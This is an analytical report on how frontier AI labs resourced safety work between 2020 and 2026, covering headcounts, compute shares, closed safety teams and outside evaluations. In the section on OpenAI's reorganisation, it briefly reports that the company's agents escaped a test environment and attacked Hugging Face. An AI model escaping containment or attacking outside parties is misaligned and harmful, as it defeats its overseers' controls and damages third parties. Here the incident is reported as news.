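# Safety resourcing at frontier AI labs, 2020–2026: staff, compute, testing time and documentation as capabilities rose

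## What counts as safety spending, and how can an outsider measure it?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, or ones close to them. Most of their spending goes into making those models stronger and selling access to them. A smaller part goes into safety work, which is the research, testing, monitoring and safeguards meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. That harm could come from a person who uses a model to plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen, or from a model that acts against its developers' wishes. As far as the public record shows, no lab has published a year-by-year account of its safety staff, budget and computing power. Outsiders have to estimate these from partial information, and their estimates depend a good deal on what they count as safety work.

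### The labs and the work

*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists five companies as the largest frontier developers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta has its Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI, called xAI for most of the period, makes Grok. The most public information is available on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

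At these companies, "safety" covers quite different jobs. Alignment researchers try to make a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend, and some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Testers check for dangerous capabilities, for example whether a model could guide a novice through making a weapon. Safeguards teams build the filters that block harmful requests. Security engineers protect a model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Policy staff write the company's rules and deal with governments.

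In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. These policies cover information security, tests for severe risks, deployment safeguards and internal accountability. Anthropic's description of its safety research, reproduced in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, is narrower. It lists as priorities ways to supervise more capable systems, interpretability, process-oriented learning (rewarding how a model reaches an answer, not only the answer) and the study of how AI systems learn and generalise. Security engineers and compliance staff would therefore count as safety staff under the published policies but not under Anthropic's research list.

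Some work can't be sorted into safety or capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both better behaved and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define capabilities work, meaning work that makes models stronger, so that a law or a voluntary pledge could cap the compute (chip time) companies spend on it. They decided that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to track what actually improves capabilities. They therefore preferred to count some harmless work as capabilities rather than leave some capabilities work uncapped. They also wanted a rule that would hold when companies relabel their activities to get around it. This approach is sensible for a cap, but it will tend to underestimate how much safety work a lab does.

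Anthropic took a similar approach in September 2026, when it published a snapshot of its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It put safety at about 6% of its AI research compute in one July week and classed work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, among other work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

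Some news reports changed the definition. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the compute went to "safety monitoring", a much narrower activity. Reuters also gave a figure of 12%, which is safety's share of the research that AI systems carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead presented the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. A reader who relied only on the news could easily have gotten the numerator or denominator wrong.

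### Level, share and adequacy

To say whether safety effort rose, we need to distinguish three things. The *safety level* is the absolute amount of staff, compute, money or time a lab gives to safety work. The *safety share* is that amount as a fraction of a stated total, such as all staff or all research compute. *Adequacy* is whether the work is enough for the danger current models pose.

The number of safety staff can rise while their share of all staff falls. If a lab grows over several years from 200 staff, 20 of them on safety, to 3,000 staff, 100 of them on safety, the number of safety staff rises fivefold but their share falls from 10% to 3.3%. A company spokesman and a critic could therefore each cite an accurate figure and give opposite impressions of the trend.

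A trend in the share of staff who work on safety is worth little unless both counts define safety staff and total staff in the same way. Suppose a lab grows from 200 people, 20 of them in safety, to 3,000 people, 100 of them in safety. The safety share falls from 10% to 3.3%. But if all 200 of the original staff were technical, and 2,000 of the later 3,000 sell, support or administer the products, safety's share of technical staff is still 10%. If the later count instead covers all staff but also treats 250 people who work on testing, misuse filters, security and policy as safety staff, the share appears to rise to 11.7%.

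It is harder to measure whether safety spending is adequate, because that requires estimating the danger as well as the effort. A lab could raise both its safety spending and the share of total spending that goes to safety, and still fall behind if its models become dangerous faster than its tests improve. A falling share could also be harmless if better tools let a small team check many more models.

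The Future of Life Institute, an outside group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies in six domains on the American school scale in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI failed. The grades are more useful for ranking labs than for measuring their effort. Anthropic led partly because of its transparency, so a lab that did a lot of safety work but published little would probably score badly.

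### The evidence and its biases

Companies know what they spend on safety, so their own statements are the most informative evidence, but also the hardest to check. A company chooses the definition, the period and whether to publish at all. An outside reader can still find weaknesses in a company's evidence, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied in part on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR also noted that Anthropic's case depends substantially on evidence the public cannot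 see.

Outside evaluators have a weakness too, because they depend on access that companies can withhold. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given it access to models and free use of them. Between August and October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to assess how fast the company's research was moving. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI data, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it.

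Leaks and former employees provide some of the information that companies don't publish. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that match or beat people at most valuable work). A former employee has inside knowledge of the team, but may be counting from memory, may have no clear rule for who belonged to it, and may have quit over the very issue in dispute. These accounts also leave out many staff, since contented employees have little reason to call a reporter and confidentiality agreements restrain some of the others.

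Outsiders can count safety staff from public profiles, team pages and author lists without relying on insiders. These counts miss people who keep no profile, and job titles are a poor guide to what people work on. A person who spends a third of the week on safety is counted either fully or not at all. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) put safety staff at about 3.4% of the total at four labs and called her headcount "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* objected that she did not define what she measured.

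Publications are easier to count than staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the piece concerned safety. It concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023. The method gives a short announcement the same weight as a year-long study. The paper acknowledges this and suggests weighting papers by number of authors instead. The method also misses unpublished work, and labs have good reasons not to publish work on security and misuse.

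Filings with regulators deserve more trust than blog posts, because false statements in them carry legal penalties. These filings are also new. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its S-1 by late October 2026. A company submits this document to the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Accounting rules require companies to report total research and development spending, but not safety spending separately, so even an honest filing may not show how much a company spends on safety. Companies also write these filings for investors, who mostly want to hear about growth.

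Testing time is an indirect measure of a lab's safety effort. Release dates are public, exact and hard to fake, so an outsider who knows when testers first received a model can work out how many days they had before launch. Testing takes staff, compute and a willingness to wait, and a launch date puts pressure on all three. A lab that cuts testing from months to days therefore gives some sign of its priorities, even if it doesn't disclose its spending.

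Outsiders can also use published safety reports to gauge safety spending. A lab needs test results to fill a system card, the document it publishes with a model to report tests, limits and safeguards. If the card is late or missing, the lab either skipped the tests or held back the results. Testing time and published reports are both imperfect measures. Automated tests can do in a day what once took a team weeks, some testing happens during training and so doesn't show up in release dates, and a report's length doesn't show how good the tests were.

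Companies could provide better evidence by logging every job they run on their chips, as Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would record the job's chip-hours, user, model and type of work, then sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argued that companies with a motive to cheat could defeat this basic version, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

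### How far capabilities and revenue rose

To judge whether safety work kept up, an outsider also needs a measure of AI capabilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. It used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and now uses more than 50. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

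METR's time horizon is a more concrete measure: the length of software task, in a skilled person's working time, that AI agents complete half the time. For commercial stakes, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated how fast the frontier companies' revenue was growing, excluding Google's Gemini.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
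| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 122 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models |
| METR time horizon, best model | 2 seconds (2019) | about 17 hours (April 2026) | METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable |
| Revenue growth of frontier companies | 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 | 8-fold in 2026 | The 2026 rate is a projection from part of the year |

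Scores from different editions of the index can't be compared directly. Earlier editions put GPT-4 at 125.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. In every edition, scores have risen and the rise has sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score has climbed by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change slightly earlier, to April 2024, with growth about 90% faster afterwards.

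The time horizons METR measures have also been growing faster, though part of the change may come from its 2026 edition, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* put the new rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. But according to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, at least, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public largely has to rely on METR's judgment.

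None of these series measures danger directly. A model can gain points on the index by getting better at mathematics, which few people consider dangerous, or at breaking into computers. The series do show how much the labs had to gain from moving quickly. Todd's figures imply that revenue grew about fifteenfold over 2024 and 2025, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

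As total compute spending grows, a fixed safety budget becomes a smaller share of it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated for Epoch that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that growth rate, the company would have to quadruple its spending on safety compute every year to keep the share constant.

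## How many people work on safety, and has their share of staff grown?

The frontier labs almost certainly employ more safety staff than they did in 2020, because the labs themselves have grown. OpenAI has about thirteen times as many employees as in 2021, and Anthropic has more than a hundred times as many as in early 2022. It is much less clear whether safety staff's share of the total has grown or shrunk, because outsiders made the available counts at different times and with different definitions. Based on these counts, Anthropic's safety share has probably fallen since its first years. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, there aren't two comparable counts to show a trend.

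### Safety teams before 2026

OpenAI and DeepMind both had small safety teams in 2020. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was too casual about safety, so some of Anthropic's early safety staff had moved there from OpenAI.

One count of the whole AI safety field covers universities, non-profits and government institutes as well as the labs. Its 2025 edition lists about 1,100 full-time equivalents (one person working full time, or two working half time), compared with about 400 in the 2022 edition. About 600 of the 1,100 do technical research, and the other 500 work on policy, advocacy and similar matters.

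The 2025 count puts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Its 2020 figures for DeepMind and OpenAI are the same, because it uses each organisation's current staff number for every year since its founding. This gives Anthropic 40 safety researchers in 2021, about as many people as the whole company employed in April 2022. The count therefore can't show whether the labs' safety teams grew.

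The rise from 400 to 1,100 also overstates the field's growth, because part of it comes from better record-keeping. Many of the organisations added in the 2025 edition were already at work in 2022. One reader noticed that each new edition raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this pattern that the latest total was still 50–100% too low.

Critics thought the numbers for the labs were especially low. The author had used judgment to estimate them from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, counting only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. The author conceded that this could miss many people who work on safety some of the time, and that the labs had been growing quickly. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another objected that the count covered only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations,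 leaving out researchers who do the same work elsewhere.

The count's fitted growth rate for technical safety researchers is 21% a year, which would roughly double a team in four years. OpenAI's total staff grew about tenfold between 2021 and 2025, from 300 to 3,000, so its safety team would have needed to grow by nearly 80% a year to keep its share of staff constant. If the team grew only as fast as the field, its share fell by almost four-fifths, though nobody has shown that it grew that slowly.

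### The March 2026 estimate

The best-known estimate of safety staffing comes from Olson's column of 18 March 2026. The labs declined to give her their numbers. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the labs' more than 11,000 employees.

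The full text of Olson's column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, partly addresses the complaint that she did not define what she measured. Glass.ai counted people who align AI tools with human values, keep the tools secure, or stop them from sending users into psychosis. It deliberately counted broadly, including people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws).

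Bug bounty participants are usually not employees, so counting them inflates the number of safety staff. But Olson acknowledged that the analysis probably left out some relevant staff, as counts from public profiles tend to do.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic, whose objection was the most specific, said Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number of people there whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. It also said safety was embedded across its key teams.

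This argument has some merit, since an engineer who builds monitoring into a product may do more for safety than a researcher with "alignment" in her title. But only the company can say how many such people it has, and Anthropic chose not to. Anthropic would also have to explain how much of each person's time goes to safety, because a definition that includes everyone who thinks about safety at work would cover most of the company.

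The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic. Mentat reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but doesn't make clear who counted them. If those numbers also came from Glass.ai, subtracting them would leave about 50 for Google DeepMind. That is close to other estimates of about 40, but it relies on subtracting figures from sources that may not match.

Labs vary widely around the 3.4% average. xAI has only a few safety staff, while OpenAI has far more. As Mentat pointed out, averaging the two makes xAI look better than it is.

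### Safety staff against total staff

To calculate shares from these counts, we need each lab's total headcount at the same date. Anthropic's is the easiest to follow. In its April 2022 funding announcement, the company described a team of around 40 people, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 since the start of that year. It had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán, hàng nghìn nhân viên*.

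The most recent figure is also the most reliable, because it comes from Anthropic's S-1 filing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites page 228 of the filing for a headcount of about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, an amended version states that headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and that date, which fits the figure of fewer than 1,000.

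Headcount estimates for the months in between differ. Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026) gave that figure in early February 2026. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs put the company at 3,830 in the first quarter, according to Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic's staff, as reported | Revelio Labs' estimate |
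|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | about 40 (Financial Express) | none |
| During 2023 | 85, rising to 300 (The Information) | 530 to 701 |
| End of 2024 | fewer than 1,000 (Tiền Phong) | 1,314 |
| Early 2026 | roughly 2,000 (Olson) | 3,830 |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 (Mowshowitz) | none |

Revelio's estimates are well above the reported figures in every period where both exist. They may include contractors, since the firm places 170 of Anthropic's workers in South Asia, at a median salary of $16,000, and 121 in sub-Saharan Africa. Sci-Tech Today's figures are also doubtful, because it gives annual growth as 13.4% although the employee numbers in the same table more than doubled over the year.

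Olson's figure of 2,000, however, looks too low. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it would have had about 3,000 employees in March 2026, when Glass.ai's count appeared. The 119 safety staff would then be about 4% of employees, compared with 6% if the total were 2,000 and 3.1% if it were 3,830. The share therefore varies by a factor of almost two across three plausible totals, even if everyone agrees on who counts as safety staff.

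Even so, Anthropic's share has very probably fallen since its early years. If it had been 4% in April 2022, fewer than two of the company's 40 staff would have worked on safety. That is hard to believe of a company that raised its first money to build AI systems people could better understand and control. Anthropic says the estimate is too low, but even if the true number were three times as high, the share would be about 12%, or five of the 40, which still seems small for a company with that purpose. Anthropic could argue that the share has held steady only by counting a large part of its engineering staff as safety staff.

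The more recent trend is less clear. To keep the safety share of its staff constant, Anthropic would have needed five times as many safety staff in September 2026 as at the end of 2024. It may have managed this, but these two counts are not evidence that it did, because they cover different groups. The 2025 field count of 40 researchers covers only technical safety and interpretability teams, while Glass.ai's 2026 count of 119 people includes security staff, temporary fellows and others.

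OpenAI has the same problem with definitions and larger gaps between counts. The Information reported that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year. Olson wrote in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* that the company had twice as many staff as Anthropic by early 2026, which would mean about 4,000 if Anthropic had 2,000. If 200 of them worked on safety, that would be 5%. The blog Intelligibberish reported in *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year. It would then need about 400 safety staff to stay at 5%.

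OpenAI's safety staff may also have shrunk before it grew, since a former researcher estimated in 2024 that nearly half of those working on AGI safety had left. Counting teams instead of people doesn't help much, because outsiders can't always tell whether a team still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

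Google DeepMind has about 4,000 employees, so 50 safety staff would be a little over 1%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepMind, because many of its staff work on scientific projects such as protein folding rather than the Gemini models, and it can draw on Google for security and policy work. The share could be several times higher if measured against only the people who build frontier models. DeepMind told Olson that it had "an extensive team" working on safety across the company, but did not say how large the team was.

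In the table of safety counts, the 2025 column covers technical safety and interpretability teams. The 2026 column covers the broader range of work that Glass.ai searched for, except where a number's origin is unclear.

| Lab | Safety staff, 2025 field count | Safety staff, March 2026 | Approximate share of staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 (Mentat; origin unclear) | 5% |
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 (Mint) | 4% |
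| Google DeepMind | 30 | about 50 (by subtraction) | 1% |
| xAI | not listed | two or three (Mentat; origin unclear) | no total available |
| Meta | 5 | not counted | no estimate |

A change in definition probably explains most of the apparent growth in OpenAI's safety staff between the two middle columns, where it rises thirteenfold in a few months and overtakes Anthropic's.

### What the labs are hiring for

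The labs' own job advertisements indicate where they are expanding. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind for Epoch AI in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, becoming the largest category at both companies. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

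Much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers use AI, such as solutions architects. These roles rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. A count of technical staff could easily include these jobs, so hiring more people for them would lower the safety share even among technical staff.

Denain and Hutcheson did not report safety roles separately, but they found that openings outside sales fell from 83% to 69% of all openings at Anthropic. Safety could have kept its share of all openings only if its openings grew faster than the average for other roles outside sales, such as research, engineering and operations. For example, to stay at 5% of all openings, safety would have had to rise from 6% to a little over 7% of openings outside sales.

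Job listings are an imprecise measure of staffing. Twenty openings could belong to a large team that is growing or to a team that doesn't exist yet, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none. Safety's share of openings could also fall while the number of safety openings rose, because the labs were advertising for many more people overall.

Figures for actual hires avoid the first problem. Sci-Tech Today reports that Anthropic hired 1,948 people between January and July 2026, including 414 (21%) in sales and sales leadership and 89 (less than 5%) in policy, legal and safeguards. But the second group includes lawyers who don't work on safety, and it leaves out alignment and interpretability researchers, who would be among the 623 technical hires. Given the site's errors elsewhere, the numbers are at best a rough guide.

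Anthropic's technical departments fell from 61% to 56% of all staff over a year, according to The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian report on the company's published internal data from October 2026. If safety staff had kept the same share of the technical departments, their share of the whole company would have fallen by about 8%, for example from 4% to 3.7%. Growth in sales and administration therefore explains only a small decline. A larger one would have to come from technical departments hiring for other work.

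### What the labs publish

Published research might show what the technical staff work on. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 study, classified the labs' publications by their titles and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share of its publications changed over time.

The share of safety publications rose over time at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. Given the labs' reputations, this would be surprising if it reflected the research itself. The author suggested that at Anthropic, the teams behind products such as Claude Code had become more vocal and attracted more public interest. The share of safety publications could then fall even if their number stayed the same.

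The study also draws on few blog posts, spread over as much as ten years, and DeepMind's index begins in 2023. The three labs' 90% confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap, so the study can't rank them with much confidence.

Readers of the cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study didn't search. The decline the study found in Anthropic's safety share could therefore come from the company moving more of its safety writing to that blog over time, without any change in the research. The author accepted the criticism and said a second version would be needed.

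DeepMind's figures are distorted in a different way. It publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to Gemini, which lowers safety's share of its papers compared with labs that do little besides language models.

At every lab, safety probably makes up a larger share of published research than of all research. Companies rarely publish research that strengthens their best models, because competitors could use it, but they are often willing to publish safety work. Safety's share of publications could also rise because a lab had become more secretive about capabilities, which outsiders could mistake for a growing commitment to safety.

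## Which safety teams were closed, and what happened to their work?

Since 2023, OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on AI safety or the company's wider purpose: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that it had also closed Preparedness, the team that assessed models for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this. In each case the company moved remaining staff or their duties to other teams. It has said little about their later work, so outsiders know that some of the work continued but not how much.

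| OpenAI team | Formed | Task | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | Closed May 2024 | Other research teams |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Assessing models for catastrophic risks | Disputed: closed July 2026, or lost only its head | Research leads for separate subjects, under the head of safety |
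| Safety Systems | By December 2023 | Releasing models safely | Moved under a research executive, July 2026 | Same work, new reporting line |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear | Preparing for AGI | Closed October 2024 | Several other departments |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Promoting the company's mission | Closed early 2026 | Members moved to other teams |

### Three new teams in 2023

The first safety team OpenAI closed in this period was its trust and safety division. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a successor. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relayed a report from The Information, OpenAI replaced the division with three more specialised teams: Safety Systems to handle the release of current models, Superalignment to study AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness to carry out safety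 assessments.

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. The team's job was to reduce "catastrophic risks", including nuclear threats (Roth, 2023, *OpenAI forms new team to assess 'catastrophic risks' of AI*). Some later accounts date the team to December 2023, when OpenAI published the rules the team worked under.

### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI had disbanded the team by the end of that week, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

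Alignment research continued at OpenAI. John Schulman, another co-founder, led it until August 2024, when he left for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November. Within six months of the closure, the company had lost the two most senior people who might have carried on the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 by August. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated departure. If he is right, the closure of the Superalignment team was only part of the decline, and may have been more a result of it than a cause.

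By his figures, OpenAI could truthfully have said that other teams took over Superalignment's research even though the number of people doing such research fell by 14, so it isn't enough to ask where a team's work went. This is one person's estimate, though, and he left OpenAI before the period ended, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues for the later number.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. OpenAI absorbed the team into other departments, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. The team's size is unclear. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards and mentioned the closure when she told colleagues why. A closure's effect on staffing can take months to appear, because people who joined to work on a particular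 problem with particular colleagues may not stay once the company moves them to other departments.

### Was Mission Alignment a safety team?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that by early 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became chief futurist.

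Reporters disagree about what OpenAI's mission alignment team did. Platformer wrote that OpenAI created it to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted an OpenAI description of a team that made AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Gizmodo wrote that the team seemed to have been the successor to Superalignment.

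Platformer's account is more convincing. The name "Mission Alignment" suggests aligning the company's staff and decisions with its mission, rather than aligning models. A group of seven was also too small to replace Superalignment, unless OpenAI had nearly given up on the problem Superalignment worked on. OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, in July 2026, months after Mission Alignment closed.

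The team may still have mattered to safety. Achiam had spent nine years researching it, and reminding executives of the company's purpose could affect how much they spend on it. But the closure is weak evidence that OpenAI reduced its technical safety research, and headlines that called it the end of an alignment team probably misled many readers. OpenAI confirmed that the seven had new roles, but without a list of those roles, outsiders can't tell whether any of them still worked on the mission.

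### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff, Zeff reported for WIRED. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain became its interim head, reporting to Glaese.

Heidecke's responsibilities had included model alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Stan also noted that the reorganisation was the second in under two years to place OpenAI's safety organisation under a research leader. The company must therefore have changed the arrangement in between, or only partly carried it out the first time.

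Chen attributed the change to faster model training and more frequent releases at OpenAI, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Neither reason implies a staff cut, and the memo as reported doesn't mention one.

Teams can also lose their leaders without closing, which a count of closed teams would miss. The model policy group in Safety Systems worked on how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. When its head, Andrea Vallone, announced in late 2025 that she would leave, OpenAI had the group report directly to Heidecke while it looked for a replacement, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. Heidecke left about seven months later.

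In August, the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were still in the middle of a messy reorganisation, according to a WIRED report cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Shortly before, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leadership twice before the dispute began. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. In spring 2025 Candela stepped down to become, in his own words, an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI announced neither change publicly.

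OpenAI doesn't appear to have filled the post again until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He held the post for about five months. All three men stayed at the company at first, but only Scandinaro moved to work that is clearly about risk. He now studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

OpenAI had also begun to divide up the team's work long before the summer of 2026. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness was now split among teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Decisions about safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that Sandhini Agarwal chaired at the time. She left in July 2026.

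The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of that month and given its duties to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and sent the same statement to several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). It added that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

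Both sides agree that Scandinaro no longer runs the preparedness work and that senior staff divide it by subject, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out. They disagree about whether a distinct Preparedness team still exists. The Next Web added a note of OpenAI's denial above its original article but left the article unchanged, and reported that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Engadget apologised for inaccurate information in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and wrote that it understood Scandinaro's move to be the only change.

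Reports also differ on whether anyone lost a job. The first version of Engadget's article referred to staff cuts that OpenAI had described as "streamlining" ahead of an IPO. The Next Web found no sign of job losses.

OpenAI's statement doesn't settle whether the team was disbanded, because it names no head of Preparedness below Jain, who is responsible for all of safety, and doesn't say how many people are on the team or whether they still work together. The Financial Times was largely right about the structure if the research leads each run their own group, even if the name survives, but "disbanded" was too strong if they still share staff and plans. Either way, the April 2025 statement suggests that the change was smaller than the headlines implied, because OpenAI had already divided the work once.

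The timing made the report more damaging. The Next Web noted that the reported closure came weeks after the Hugging Face attack and just before OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, though it acknowledged that this order doesn't show that one event caused another. OpenAI's August decision to slow the work shows that the company could still respond to a dangerous test result without a separate head of Preparedness. But this is a single case, it came after the attack had drawn the attention of lawmakers and regulators, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

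### Safety teams at other labs

The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had made a similar change, breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most of the members to its generative AI products. In early 2024, Google DeepMind instead brought its safety researchers together in an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. The available staff estimates for DeepMind are too rough to show whether its safety work grew as a result.

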